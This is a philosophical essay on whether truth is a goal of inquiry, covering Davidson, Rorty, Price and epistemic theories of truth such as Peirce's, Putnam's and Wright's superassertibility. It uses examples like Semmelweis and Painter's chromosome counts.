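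If the first two premises hold, nobody can recognise truth on reaching it, and the third premise then rules it out as a goal. Davidson left room for a harmless sense of "the pursuit of truth", in which it means collecting more evidence or checking one's calculations, and so becoming more confident. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, reads him as agreeing with Rorty that truth should go as a goal, so long as that goal is supposed to demand something beyond justifying one's beliefs. (Rorty got there by a different route, from the claim that aiming at truth makes no difference to what inquirers do.)

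Davidson thought that the pragmatists had noticed the same conflict but were wrong to resolve it by giving up truth's objectivity. They wanted to keep truth as a goal and thought a goal must be something people can recognise, so they identified truth with the beliefs that had best survived testing, which people can recognise. Davidson instead held that truth is objective and is not a goal.

Dewey fits this description well. The walker can tell when her inquiry has closed, but Dewey holds that the truth of her judgment depends on how that inquiry went, and Davidson denies this dependence in his first premise.

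Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, already held something close to Davidson's view that truth is objective but not a goal, and for a similar reason. In an essay of 1877 he wrote that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion", because a firm belief satisfies us completely, whether it is true or false. As Olsson (2015) notes in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, Peirce also wrote in that essay of real things whose characters do not depend on anyone's opinions about them.

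### Must a goal be recognisable?

If the third premise is false, truth can be both objective and a goal. Olsson's article has material for testing that premise, although he is arguing against Peirce and Rorty and does not discuss Davidson's argument.

Olsson starts from a debate between Engel and Rorty, published in 2007 as *What's the Use of Truth?*. Engel took Rorty to be arguing that truth could be a goal or norm of inquiry only if there were a real property for inquirers to aim at, and that there is no such property. Engel replied that a norm doesn't require one. But he conceded that truth is not a goal in any profound sense, and defended only what he called an innocent sense, in which beliefs aim at truth because people who discover that a belief is false try to change it. Olsson thinks Engel conceded too much.

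To show this, Olsson borrows a theory of goal-setting that Sven Ove Hansson and Karin Edvardsson developed in Stockholm from research on management. On their theory, a goal is rational if adopting it does enough to help a person reach it. As a first approximation, adopting a goal G helps a person S when

P(S attains G | S adopts G) > P(S attains G).

The same holds if adopting G makes S more likely to get closer to it, which lets in visionary goals such as Sweden's "Vision Zero" for road deaths. (Without some further condition the theory would also favour trivial goals like raising one's hand, so Olsson uses it only to choose between goals that are already attractive.)

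The theory calls recognisability "end-state evaluability". A goal has this feature if people can know whether they have achieved it. A good goal also gives people a direction, lets them measure their progress and makes them want to try, but these features can conflict. For example, a coach can tell a team to win twelve of its twenty games by at least two goals, win three more by at least one, and never lose by more than one, or he can tell it to beat everybody hands down. The first instruction is far more precise, but the team may well play better with the second.

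By this theory's standards, Davidson has found a real fault in truth as a goal, but truth's other merits as a goal might outweigh it. Olsson's example of a pollutant detector is a better parallel than Vision Zero, where anyone can count road deaths and the only difficulty is that the number may never reach zero. In his example, the only device for detecting a dangerous pollutant sometimes misfires. A technician could aim to use the device and correctly determine whether the air is clean, or she could aim merely to use the device. Afterward, she can't tell whether she has achieved the first aim or only the second. That doesn't mean she should settle for the second, because finding out whether people are breathing poison is a better reason to measure carefully.

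Olsson concludes that inquirers should keep both goals, truth for inspiration and justification for practical guidance. He compares them to a university that wants to produce good research but also counts citations and peer-reviewed articles because quality is hard to assess. If the university dropped quality as a goal and kept only the counts, nobody's instructions would change, but the staff might well become discouraged.

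Whether truth motivates people more than justification does is an empirical question, and Olsson offers no measurements of inquirers. Some of the research he summarises even suggests the opposite, since it found that people try harder when given explicit, specific goals than when told to do their best, and "find the truth" is not very specific. Peter Kroes, who commented on an earlier version of the argument, worried that people who care passionately about a goal they cannot check may persuade themselves that they have reached it, and then defend "their" truth at almost any cost. He cited religious dogmatism and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's description of scientists clinging to old theories. Olsson answers that Kuhn considered such commitment necessary for ordinary scientific progress, which addresses the scientific example but not religious dogmatism.

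Davidson's third premise is about what can be a goal at all, while the Stockholm theory is about which goals are wise, so an everyday example is a better test of the premise. A woman wants every copy of an old photograph of herself destroyed. She deletes her own, writes to former friends and gets a website to take one down. She will know that she has failed if another copy turns up, but nobody will ever be able to confirm that she has succeeded, because there could always be one more somewhere. She plainly has a goal, and it explains everything she does. Her goal is not just to search carefully, because she would mind very much if a copy surfaced in a place that no reasonable search would have covered, and someone who wanted only to search carefully would have no reason to mind.

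So the third premise is false as it stands. A defender of Davidson could reply that the woman at least knows what a copy of the photograph looks like, so she can recognise each one she destroys as progress. Perhaps a goal is acceptable even if nobody can recognise when they have reached it, so long as people can tell that they are getting closer. In Olsson's example, a traveller to Geneva needs to know whether she is heading the right way and how far she still has to go. He suggests that inquirers can likewise approach truth by moving to beliefs nearer to it.

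A Davidsonian would naturally answer that "this belief is nearer the truth than that one" is just another belief, which rests on the same kind of evidence and has no special mark showing that it is true. Painter's research supports this. In 1921 he reported that his clearest slides showed only 46 chromosomes, but two years later he settled on 48. Anyone following his work would have said he was getting closer to the answer. He was actually moving away from it, but biologists can say so now only because they accept 46.

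This shows that evidence of progress can mislead, but so can road signs on the way to Geneva. The third premise is ambiguous about what recognising a goal requires. If it requires certainty of having reached the goal, then nobody can aim to reach Geneva, since a tired driver might mistake Lausanne for it. If it requires only good evidence, then truth meets the requirement too. By Tarski's schema, "People have 46 chromosomes" is true if and only if people have 46 chromosomes, so good evidence that people have 46 chromosomes is equally good evidence that the sentence is true.

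Davidson's best reply is probably to accept this and deny that it damages his view. Tjio and Levan wanted to know how many chromosomes people have. They could recognise a well-supported answer, and saying that they also wanted the truth does not give them a second thing to look for. On this reading, Davidson denies only that truth is a further goal beyond the right answers to particular questions. That is much easier to believe than the claim that truth is not a goal at all, but it concedes most of what his opponents wanted. Someone who wants to know how many chromosomes people have wants the actual number, and will not be content with 48 merely because the best slides of the day support it.

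## Justification to a community in Rorty, and the replies

Rorty agreed with Davidson that truth is not a goal, but he argued for this from what inquirers do.

### A difference that makes no difference

Rorty's *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (1998, first published in 1995) starts from a principle he attributes to pragmatists generally: "if something makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy."

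A woman who thinks her train leaves at 9:40 but has begun to doubt it can look at the timetable, ask at the ticket office or try to remember when it left last week. Each of these gives her a reason for or against her belief. Once she has weighed the reasons, there is no further step in which she checks whether the belief is true. Rorty writes, "I cannot bypass justification and confine my attention to truth." He follows Peirce in dismissing as make-believe any doubt so general that nothing could resolve it, such as Descartes's worry that a demon deceives him about everything. He concludes that assessing truth and assessing justification are the same activity when the question is what to believe now.

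She would still be relying on another belief if she went to the platform and watched the train pull out at 9:40. Watching gives her the belief that the train is leaving, and that belief is her reason for thinking she had the time right. Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. As Knowles explains, Rorty took this to mean that nobody gets at the truth directly, whether by experience or by intellectual insight.

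So far the argument shows only that people pursue truth and justification in the same way, not that the two are a single goal. Wrenn (2005), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry*, illustrates this with Rorty's example of an ancient archer who wants to hit bull's-eyes and also to please the goddess Diana. If Diana exists and only bull's-eyes please her, the archer does exactly the same things for both goals, but they are still two goals, because pleasing Diana is different from hitting the target. Rorty can say that the archer has only one real goal because Diana doesn't exist.

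He therefore needs deflationism as well as the pragmatist principle. The full argument goes like this:

1. The only way to try to get true beliefs is to try to get justified ones.
2. Truth is not a further property that justified beliefs might have or lack, just as Diana is not a further person whom the archer might please.
3. So people who say that they aim at truth as well as justification are really aiming only at justification.

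The comparison with Diana is less fair than it looks, because someone who denies that truth is a property can still believe in trains and departure times, and can want her belief about when a train leaves to match when it actually leaves. Wrenn, who accepts deflationism, makes essentially this reply. He says that to aim at truth is just to try, for any claim, to believe it if and only if things are as claimed.

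### Audiences and the cautionary use of "true"

Rorty recognised three uses of the word "true". People use it to endorse what someone has said, to state instances of Tarski's schema, and to caution, as in "Your belief is perfectly justified, but perhaps not true." The third use looks awkward for him because the speaker seems to be contrasting justification with something else.

Rorty thought that calling a belief justified but perhaps not true contrasts one audience with another, where an audience is any group of people with standards for which beliefs are acceptable. The speaker is warning that a better audience might exist, now or in the future, to which she could not justify the belief. On this account, a biologist in 1930 who said that the figure of 48 chromosomes was well supported but perhaps not true was warning that someone with better slides might not accept it. Rorty argued that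 we can always imagine an audience that knows more or has thought of more alternatives, and he concluded that there is no ideal audience whose approval would guarantee truth.

Wrenn suggests a simpler reading, in which "justified, but perhaps not true" means "justified, but perhaps it isn't so." The biologist is saying that the evidence for 48 chromosomes is good but that people may have a different number. This is a remark about chromosomes, and it would have been just as apt if no better microscopist had ever come along.

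Rorty also rejected the idea that truth explains success. Suppose we say that a man found the right house because his belief about its location was true. Rorty called such statements promissory notes for explanations. For Rorty, the real explanation gives the details, such as which street the man thought the house was on. That seems right, but the details also have to include where the house was. If he thought it was on Elm Street, he found it because of that belief and because the house was on Elm Street. Rorty has shown that the explanation doesn't need the word "true", but it still has to include the facts that the belief is about.

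### Wright's proof

Rorty's essay began as a review of *Truth and Objectivity* by the British philosopher Crispin Wright. Wright argued there that even the slightest account of truth makes it different from warrant, by which he meant justification on the evidence someone has. His proof uses only Tarski's schema and the word "not":

1. "P" is true if and only if P.
2. The schema holds for any plain statement, including a denial. So "not-P" is true if and only if not-P.
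3. If two claims stand or fall together, so do their denials. So, from line 1, "P" is not true if and only if not-P.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give: "not-P" is true if and only if "P" is not true.

Replacing "true" with "warranted" in the last line gives: "not-P" is warranted if and only if "P" is not warranted. This fails whenever there is no evidence either way. If someone tosses a coin into a deep river and nobody sees how it lands, the claim that it landed heads is not warranted. By the altered line, the claim that it did not land heads would then be warranted. The same reasoning applies to tails, so people on the bank would be entitled to say that the coin landed neither heads nor tails, although they know it landed one way or the other.

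So "true" and "warranted" behave differently when combined with "not", and they can't mean the same thing. Dewey could escape by rejecting the first line, since he held that untested claims are neither true nor false. But he would have to allow that the coin may have landed heads while "The coin landed heads" is not true, which is hard to accept. (Wright himself went on to ask whether a more durable kind of justification, which he called superassertibility, could do better than ordinary warrant.)

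Wright also noticed that any reason for thinking a claim warranted is a reason for thinking it true, so in practice a person who tries to follow either standard will do what the other requires. He still concluded that truth and warrant are distinct norms, since a claim can meet one and fail the other.

Rorty accepted the proof. He agreed that people can understand how a belief might be justified without being true, as Knowles reports, but he denied that they can make any use of this when forming beliefs. If one person on the riverbank is told to say "heads" only if it is true, and another only if she has good evidence, both will keep quiet or both will look for a diver.

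Rorty seems to be right about a single decision. But people also assess other people's beliefs, look back at their own past beliefs, and decide which kinds of evidence to trust. If the distinction between truth and justification matters anywhere in practice, it should matter in these cases.

### What someone who cares about truth does differently

Wrenn starts with other people's beliefs, using characters from *The Simpsons*. Homer believes that his son Bart has been arrested. If his wife Marge calls the belief justified, she is committed to agreeing with him unless she has evidence that he lacks. If she calls it true, she is committed to agreeing with him outright, but not to thinking his reasons are good, since he may have hallucinated the arrest after eating a strange pepper and be right by chance.

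Marge also has to investigate different things. To find out whether Homer's belief is justified, she asks why he holds it and whether he has ignored anything. She finds out whether it is true by asking where Bart is, and uses Homer's reasons only as possible clues.

A defender of Rorty can answer that Marge decides whether Homer's belief is true by deciding whether she would be justified in sharing it. The example would then show only that judging one's own justification differs from judging someone else's. Wrenn therefore turns to a person's own beliefs. If being justified means meeting the community's standards, someone who wants only justification has no reason to ask whether those standards are any good, but someone who wants to believe that Bart has been arrested only if he has been arrested does have a reason.

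Suppose everyone in town believes whatever the local newspaper prints. Someone who wants to meet the town's standard can read the paper and stop there, but someone who wants to know about Bart may remember that the paper got the last three arrests wrong and call the police station. So the two aims can lead people to act differently when they are deciding what to believe now.

Another, quicker way to make a belief acceptable to an audience is to change what the audience accepts. If the newspaper's owner persuades the town that his paper never errs, every belief based on it becomes justified to the town. Someone whose goal was justification to that audience has then succeeded and has no reason to regard this as cheating, even though it brings no one closer to finding out about Bart.

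Rorty spoke of "unforced agreement" and was not recommending that people satisfy whichever audience they happen to have. To say whose standards were better, he appealed to people "always willing to hear the other side", the sort of people he hoped to be at his best. Such people wouldn't let a newspaper owner persuade them that he is infallible. Justification by these higher standards is much closer to truth, so perhaps people who aim at it don't need to aim at truth as well.

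Wrenn argues that it does the opposite. He imagines people inquiring into whether protons are larger than electrons without caring about the truth of the matter. If deflationism is right, not caring whether "Protons are larger than electrons" is true amounts to not caring whether protons are larger than electrons. Pragmatists hold that this claim comes down to its practical consequences, so these inquirers don't care whether the consequences occur. But a well-informed and imaginative audience would check exactly those consequences. So the inquirers don't care whether their belief would survive that audience's scrutiny, and therefore don't care about justification by the higher standards either. Anyone who does care about it is already aiming at truth.

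Rorty also avoided the word "truth" because he thought it sounds like a fixed goal only to people who picture inquiry as getting closer to reality as it is in itself. Without that picture, he wrote, aiming at truth means hoping to justify one's beliefs to as many and as large audiences as possible, which is an "ever-retreating goal". This complaint resembles Davidson's premise that a goal must be recognisable, and Olsson attacks both on similar grounds. Wrenn responds to the worry about the misleading picture by arguing that a word can encourage bad metaphysics without implying it, and that philosophers who say "truth" can explain what they mean.

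### The reformer and the encyclopedia

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna, concluded that doctors were killing women in childbirth by carrying something on their hands from the dissecting room to the maternity ward. He made them wash in chlorinated lime, and the ward's death rate fell from roughly 10% to 1 or 2%. Many leading doctors still rejected his explanation, which fitted no accepted theory of disease and which he was slow to publish. He died in 1865, before most of the profession accepted it.

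Semmelweis's claim was not justified by the standards of that profession, but Rorty would not have told him to keep quiet. Rorty wrote that many social movements and intellectual revolutions "get started by people making unwarranted assertions". Knowles notes that the political theorist Michael Bacon uses this remark to defend Rorty. On Rorty's account, a reformer speaks to a better audience than the one in front of him, perhaps one that does not exist yet.

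This account gives an odd picture of what Semmelweis was doing. He supported his claim by pointing to the deaths, not by predicting that later doctors would agree with him. If they had never agreed, women would have gone on dying of the infection, and he would still have been right about the cause.

Cranks also appeal to future audiences, and some eventually win them. Rorty allowed for this when he said that unwarranted assertions had launched blameworthy movements as well as praiseworthy ones. To distinguish Semmelweis from a crank who eventually wins a following, Rorty has to say that Semmelweis's later audience was better informed and not just different. The later doctors were better informed about what hands carry and how infection spreads, and it is hard to see what that means except that they had found out something true. Rorty could answer that people today call those doctors better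 informed by today's standards, since they have no others. People do use today's standards to make that judgment, but they are still judging whether the doctors knew more about infection.

Rorty's account is more attractive when applied to moral reformers. The first person to argue that a familiar practice is cruel may have no evidence comparable to the death rate, and much of her achievement may be changing what people count as cruelty. Whether she has also discovered something depends on whether there are moral facts, and philosophers have never agreed about that.

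Wikipedia supports Rorty's view better, because it was designed to use justification as its standard. Its verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check material against a reliable published source. For years the policy's wording was "verifiability, not truth". Editors may not add a claim just because they are certain it is true. If Wikipedia had existed in 1847, its editors would have been right to report Semmelweis's theory as one doctor's view, which most authorities rejected.

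The rule is sensible because anonymous volunteers can establish what medical journals have printed about the cause of childbed fever, even though they have no good way to settle an argument about the cause itself. Thousands of people have written a useful encyclopedia this way without having to agree about what is true.

But the rule works only because the doctors, reporters and historians whom the editors cite go and look for themselves. Editors also prefer sources with a reputation for checking facts. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, the "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them in support. Every step after the first met somebody's standard, but the resulting agreement rested only on the student's invention. Wikipedia's rules forbid citing sources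 that rely on Wikipedia. If acceptance were all that mattered, there would be little reason for this ban, because circular citation produces acceptance very efficiently.

(The case has a twist. Once enough people used the nickname, it became true that people call the animal a Brazilian aardvark. Acceptance can make such a claim true because the claim is about what people say. It did not make the coati an aardvark.)

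### McDowell, Ramberg and getting things right

Rorty resisted truth as a standard partly for political reasons. He wanted people to free themselves from every non-human authority, and he thought "Reality", as philosophers spoke of it, had taken over the role of God. To him, saying that beliefs must answer to the world sounded like asking people to submit to something outside the human conversation.

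The philosopher John McDowell shared some of this suspicion. In a 2000 essay, he agreed that the idea of a Reality hidden behind everything people can say about it is worth giving up. But he thought Rorty had also thrown out the ordinary idea that a claim's correctness depends on what the claim is about. One of McDowell's examples was cold fusion, nuclear fusion at around room temperature, which two chemists claimed in 1989 to have achieved. A speaker can follow the rule of saying that cold fusion has been achieved only if his fellow scientists will let him get away with it. This differs from the rule of saying so only if cold fusion has been achieved, which refers to cold fusion itself and not to any hidden Reality.

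McDowell's point also helps explain why scientists' approval is worth having. Researchers who doubted the 1989 announcement tried to repeat the experiment and measured heat and radiation. A chemist has reason to care about their verdict because they were checking for fusion. If each researcher had been checking only what the others would approve, nobody's approval would have been evidence about fusion.

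Bjørn Ramberg, a philosopher much more sympathetic to Rorty than most of his critics were, persuaded him to change his mind. According to Knowles, Rorty had until then held that language and the world have only causal relations. In his view, rain causes people to say "It's raining", but the sentence does not also get the rain right. He had also refused to give any special status to talk of beliefs, desires and reasons, because he thought that people who did so were assuming that physics has a special claim to describe what is real.

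Ramberg replied that this kind of talk is special for another reason. People can use a vocabulary, including that of physics, only if they treat one another as speakers who mean and believe things. He drew on Davidson's triangulation to argue that treating others this way requires the idea that they get things right or wrong. So saying anything requires the idea of getting things right, and Rorty could accept that idea without returning to Reality with a capital R.

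Rorty accepted this in a reply published in 2000. He said that people get particular things right, like snow and tables, but not the world as it is in itself. He did not think he was giving up much, and he could still hold that people aim at truth only by way of justification. But his critics had mostly asked for no more than he now allowed. If inquirers are trying to get snow right, then a mistaken belief about snow fails at something they were trying to do, even if it satisfies everyone.

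Knowles is not sure that Rorty should have conceded. Rorty liked to describe humans as clever animals, continuous with the rest of nature. That picture is hard to reconcile with the argument that the vocabulary of belief is a precondition of all description, and with Davidson's view that only creatures with language have beliefs. Knowles thinks that readers should therefore distinguish Rorty's position before the concession from his position after it, and that much of the later debate has gone wrong because people defend one position by quoting statements of the other.

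### Speakers who never disagree

Voparil (2026) quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection that if validity for us replaces truth, nothing explains why a person should try to reach agreement. If a claim is justified to my group and its denial is justified to yours, each of us already has everything justification can provide, and we could stop without agreeing.

Huw Price turned a similar worry into a thought experiment. He first presented it in July 1999 at a workshop in Canberra that Rorty attended, and published it in 2003 as "Truth as Convenient Friction". Price, a pragmatist and deflationist, accepted Rorty's principle that a norm has to make a difference to what people do, and argued that truth does make such a difference.

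He imagined a tribe called the Mo'ans, short for "merely opinionated asserters". They have two norms for making statements. They criticise a speaker who says something he doesn't believe or who lacks good reasons by his own standards. They have no norm that a statement be true. Suppose one Mo'an says that the bridge is safe and another says that it isn't. If each is sincere and has reasons, neither thinks the other has done anything wrong, so the conversation ends.

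Real people don't behave like this. When two people disagree about a bridge, each thinks the other is mistaken, even if the other is honest and has thought carefully, and they often go on to argue. Price concluded that ordinary speakers follow a third norm, on which a claim is at fault simply because it is false. He wrote, "Truth is the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another." Without it, people would just state their opinions in turn.

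He supported this by pointing out that people do behave like the Mo'ans about matters of taste. If one person thinks strawberry ice cream is best and another prefers chocolate, neither regards the other as at fault. That people can suspend the third norm in such cases suggests that it normally applies.

Rorty first replied that what matters is whether people need to act together. They argue about whether to send weapons to Ukraine because they have to decide what to do. They don't argue about ice cream because each person can have the flavour they like. Rorty added that people would soon argue about that too if manufacturers announced that they would make only one flavour.

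Price answered that people don't limit their arguments to questions that matter for joint action. Philosophers argue for years about questions that don't, and people also argue about whether a given question matters for joint action.

Knowles thinks this reply of Rorty's is better than Price allowed. People drop many arguments with a "Whatever..." when pursuing them isn't worth the trouble. Rorty also wanted to change how people talk, so he could say they ought to drop more of them. Knowles still grants that Price describes existing practice more accurately than the earlier Rorty does.

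The reply also fails to distinguish ending an argument from withdrawing a judgment. Two historians who disagree about the day Caesar crossed the Rubicon may get bored and drop the subject, but each still thinks the other is wrong. A Mo'an would not think the other speaker wrong, and neither would someone whose friend prefers chocolate. We would expect this difference from Price's third norm but not from the need for cooperation.

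### Can there be Mo'ans at all?

Rorty's next reply was that the thought experiment makes no sense, because language and justification are social from the start. Nobody could have reasons purely by his own standards, as the Mo'ans are supposed to, so no such tribe could exist. Price readily agreed that the Mo'ans are nearly impossible to imagine. His point was that the third norm is so basic to human conversation that people can barely recognise a practice without it as conversation. Rorty had cited Davidson in support, and Price now argues that the appeal backfires. This is plausible, since Davidson thought that nobody has beliefs without grasping that beliefs can be mistaken.

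Still, Rorty's objection suggests a fairer test, which replaces the Mo'ans with a tribe that has shared standards of evidence and criticises anyone who violates them, but never asks whether the standards themselves are any good. This tribe's norms are social from the start, so Rorty can't call it incoherent on the same grounds, and its members would argue about bridges. But in such a tribe Semmelweis's colleagues could have criticised him for breaking the accepted standards, and he could not have replied that doctors who followed those standards were failing to detect what was killing women. Price had made a related point in his original paper. Even if justification needs community standards, people can challenge those standards and have repeatedly done so.

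Bacon in 2012 and the philosopher David Macarthur in 2020 defended Rorty by replying that he never thought of standards as fixed. Macarthur, as quoted by Knowles, says that a person who already meets her community's norms comes under "immediate normative pressure" to revise her views when better information, arguments or methods appear. On this reading, neither the Mo'ans nor a tribe that never questions its standards would be Rorty's ideal. Bacon concluded that Price's distinction marks no real difference.

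Whether this works depends on what "better" means. If information and methods count as better only when they meet the community's present standards, they do not support Semmelweis, because his evidence did not meet those standards. If they count as better because they are more likely to show what causes childbed fever, the pressure to revise has the same source as Price's third norm.

Knowles makes a similar diagnosis, separating Rorty's earlier view from his later one, which accepts that inquiry tries to get things right. Bacon and Macarthur both rely on the later view. Price has little to object to in it, but only because Rorty has moved most of the way towards Price's position. Bacon and Macarthur's defence doesn't work for the earlier view. Knowles adds that neither of them explains why disagreements about ice cream are different, which Rorty's own first reply at least tried to do.

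### Knowles's dilemma for Price

Price wanted to explain the third norm, truth, as well as show that people follow it. He calls himself a global expressivist, meaning that he explains every kind of talk, from physics to ethics, by what it does for the people who use it and not by a special relation between words and reality. He explains the truth norm by a natural human tendency to treat contrary opinions as faulty. He says this tendency makes people argue, and that they make progress together by arguing.

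Knowles, developing an objection by Paul Showler, asks what would happen if people came to believe this explanation. Suppose two friends arguing about politics learn that they are doing so only because they inherited a tendency to find disagreement irritating. They might reasonably wonder why they should continue.

Price had anticipated the worry. He thought that learning where our concern for truth comes from could no more make us stop caring about it than learning where our desires for food and sex come from could make us stop wanting them. If the knowledge did prove destabilising, he said, that would be a reason to keep it quiet, not to think it false. Showler suspects that people could stop caring about truth. Somebody who has watched enough moral and political arguments go nowhere might well decide that there is no truth to find in them, and give up.

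Knowles thinks Price can meet the challenge only by saying more about what the norm is for, and that both available answers are bad for him.

Price could say that the norm serves a social purpose. The psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, for example, have proposed that people evolved to argue mainly to persuade others. But people ordinarily distinguish convincing someone with reasons from wearing him down or threatening him. If the purpose of arguing is only to persuade, a person who learns this loses much of her motive for preferring reasons to these other methods, and she may stop seeking the truth.

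Alternatively, Price could say that the norm keeps people's beliefs in line with their surroundings. Learning this would not undermine the norm. But then some beliefs, such as those about rabbits and bridges, would have to fit the surroundings, while others, perhaps those about value or beauty, would not. Global expressivists deny this division between talk that represents the world and talk that only seems to. Knowles concludes that pragmatists like Price and Rorty must either keep a strict naturalism, which may leave them unable to make sense of assertion, or accept truth as a norm and give up some of the naturalism.

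The dilemma is a serious problem for Price's explanation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the behaviour he was explaining. People treat even a sincere and well-supported claim as mistaken if it is false, whatever the origin of the habit. And someone with no commitment to global expressivism can accept that the norm helps to keep beliefs in line with the surroundings. People who took a disagreement about whether a bridge was safe as a sign that somebody was wrong, and went to look, would have had fewer accidents than people who ignored it. Learning that the habit survived for this reason gives nobody a reason to abandon it.

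## Justification under ideal conditions, and truths out of reach

Rorty thought that no audience could be so good that its approval guaranteed truth. Other philosophers have tried to describe such an audience by identifying truth with what people would be justified in believing if inquiry went on long enough or took place in ideal conditions. The proposal is a compromise, because it explains truth through justification without letting any actual community settle what is true. On this view, Painter was justified in saying that humans have 48 chromosomes, but his figure was false even in 1923 because better slides would show it to be wrong. Semmelweis was right even while his profession rejected him, because further inquiry would support his claims.

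### From Peirce to superassertibility

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce (1878) began by asking what practical difference a concept makes. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. Real things affect us by causing beliefs, so Peirce asked how true beliefs differ from beliefs in fictions. He answered that investigation leads people to agree on the true ones. One scientist might work out the speed of light from the transits of Venus and another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results may disagree at first, but they converge as each scientist improves their method. Peirce defined the truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

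Peirce allowed that human perversity might make everyone accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts. The claim would still be false, because another species that investigated the question far enough would reach a different answer.

Philosophers now usually state the view in terms of what people would believe, whether or not anyone ever gets that far. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, doubts that Peirce ever held exactly this view, but in substance the "Peircean" formula he discusses is:

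P is true if and only if people would believe P if they appraised it at the ideal limit of inquiry.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) wrote in 1981 that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability". He compared ideal conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about although nobody can make one. Many readers took him to be repeating Peirce, but in 1990 he protested that he had never imagined a single state of inquiry that would be ideal for every question. Some answers even exclude others. If inquirers establish that nobody will ever verify or refute a certain claim, they cannot also find out whether that claim is true. So Putnam gave each claim its own conditions:

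P is true if and only if people would believe P if they appraised it in conditions good enough for judging P.

Someone is in good conditions to judge "There is a chair in my study" when they are looking around the study with the lights on, sober and with normal eyesight. This is a large improvement on Peirce's standard, because finding out about a chair doesn't require a completed science.

Wright's superassertibility removes the ideal conditions. A claim is superassertible if someone has or could get a warrant for it, and some such warrant would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. Peirce and Putnam ask what people would believe in a perfect or very good position, whereas Wright asks whether a warrant based on ordinary evidence would last. Tjio and Levan's count of 46 chromosomes is superassertible if no later discovery could overturn the case for it.

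Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many tests can go wrong even in ideal conditions, so a freak result could undermine the evidence for a true claim. Wright later said that everyone in this tradition should have allowed for a similar worry from the start, for instance by asking what people would *mostly* believe in good conditions. This repair seems reasonable, though it makes the definition of truth less exact.

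### Lost facts

Suppose that 23 people gathered in a room above a shop one afternoon in March 1820. Nobody counted them or wrote anything down, and everyone who was there is dead. On the ordinary view, "There were 23 people in the room" is true, and the lack of evidence limits only what historians can know.

Peirce considered cases like this, which he called "minute facts of history, forgotten never to be recovered". He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to assume that a clear question would stay unanswered however far people carried the investigation. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of, and he asked what people might know after a million years of science.

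The stars are a bad parallel, though, because their light kept arriving while people learned how to analyse it, whereas whatever traces the meeting left have been disappearing ever since. Another million years of science might help less than one visitor counting the people in 1820 would have. Peirce is right that nobody can be sure the number is lost for good. But that isn't enough to support his definition, which implies that if investigation would never settle on 23, there weren't 23 people in the room.

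Putnam's formula handles the case better. Someone in the room with good light and time to count would have believed that there were 23 people. Nobody can go back to 1820, but the formula doesn't require that anyone can now attain those conditions. Wright stresses this point, which Putnam seems to have undervalued. By the early 1990s Putnam had given up defining truth through justification, partly because of cases like that of Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of killing her father and stepmother with an axe. Perhaps nobody will ever establish whether she did it. Putnam now said that if the claim that she killed them is true, it is true simply because she killed them. Wright thinks Putnam could have kept most of his earlier view, because an eyewitness would have been well placed to judge.

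But if the person counting is an extra visitor, she is the 24th person in the room. She will correctly believe that there are 24 people, so under Putnam's formula, "There were 23" is false. Having one of the 23 do the counting avoids this problem, but other cases have no similar solution.

Superassertibility does worse if "could get a warrant" covers only evidence that people can still obtain. Then no answer to how many people were in the room is superassertible, so none is true, although the room certainly held some number of people. Wright's own proof about negation, which he used to separate truth from warrant, becomes a problem for superassertibility too. "The number was odd" and "The number was not odd" both lack a lasting warrant, but one of them must be true. Wright tried to prove that superassertibility satisfies Tarski's schema, but Smith, in *Superassertibility and the Equivalence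 Schema*, argues that the proof fails. Wright could let "could" include what people might have found out in 1820, but this brings back Putnam's imagined observer and the problem of where to put her.

### When the claim is about inquiry

Nearly everyone believes that inquiry will never reach its ideal limit. By the Peircean formula, this claim is true only if people who had reached the limit would believe that nobody ever would reach it. They would not believe this, so the formula implies that a very plausible claim is false.

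In 1982 the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga derived a stranger result. Wright's simplified version starts from the Peircean formula. Defenders of the formula must treat it as a necessary truth, since they offer it as an account of what truth is. Let Q be the claim "Conditions are ideal for inquiry."

1. Suppose that conditions could be ideal without the inquirers believing Q.
2. Q would then be true, but people in ideal conditions would not believe it. This contradicts the formula.
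3. So, necessarily, if conditions are ideal, the inquirers believe that they are.
4. It follows that people would believe Q if conditions were ideal.
5. By the formula, anything that people would believe in ideal conditions is true. So Q is true, and conditions are ideal already.

Nobody accepts this conclusion. Wright points out that if we start from the natural thought that a claim is true exactly when an omniscient being would believe it, similar reasoning would prove that such a being exists. He concludes that the form of the definition is wrong. Putting people in a position to judge a claim can change whether it is true, as happened with the 24th visitor.

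Putnam's separate conditions for each claim do not cure this. Take "Nobody will ever think about the chair in that study." This must be true of countless dull chairs, but anyone who judges it has to think about the chair. By Putnam's formula it is therefore never true. It is never superassertible either, since nobody could get a warrant for it without making it false. (Superassertibility does cope with the claim that inquiry will never reach its ideal limit, because we already have good reasons for that claim and they might well last.)

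Wright's repair is to move the good conditions to the front:

If people appraised P in good enough conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed it.

This handles the chair example correctly, because someone who thought about the chair would make the claim false and would not believe it. Wright adds that defenders must be able to describe the good conditions in ordinary terms such as light, eyesight and distance. If "good enough" just meant "whatever it takes to be right", anybody could accept the principle. With that requirement, the principle still rules out the possibility that a theory could meet every standard people have for theories and yet be false.

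But Wright concedes that the repaired principle no longer analyses truth. It implies that a careful person counting heads in 1820 would have got the number right, but it doesn't explain what makes "There were 23" true when nobody counted. The obvious answer is that there were 23 people. Someone who thinks truth has nothing to do with justification can still agree that people in a well-lit room count heads correctly.

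### Fitch's argument

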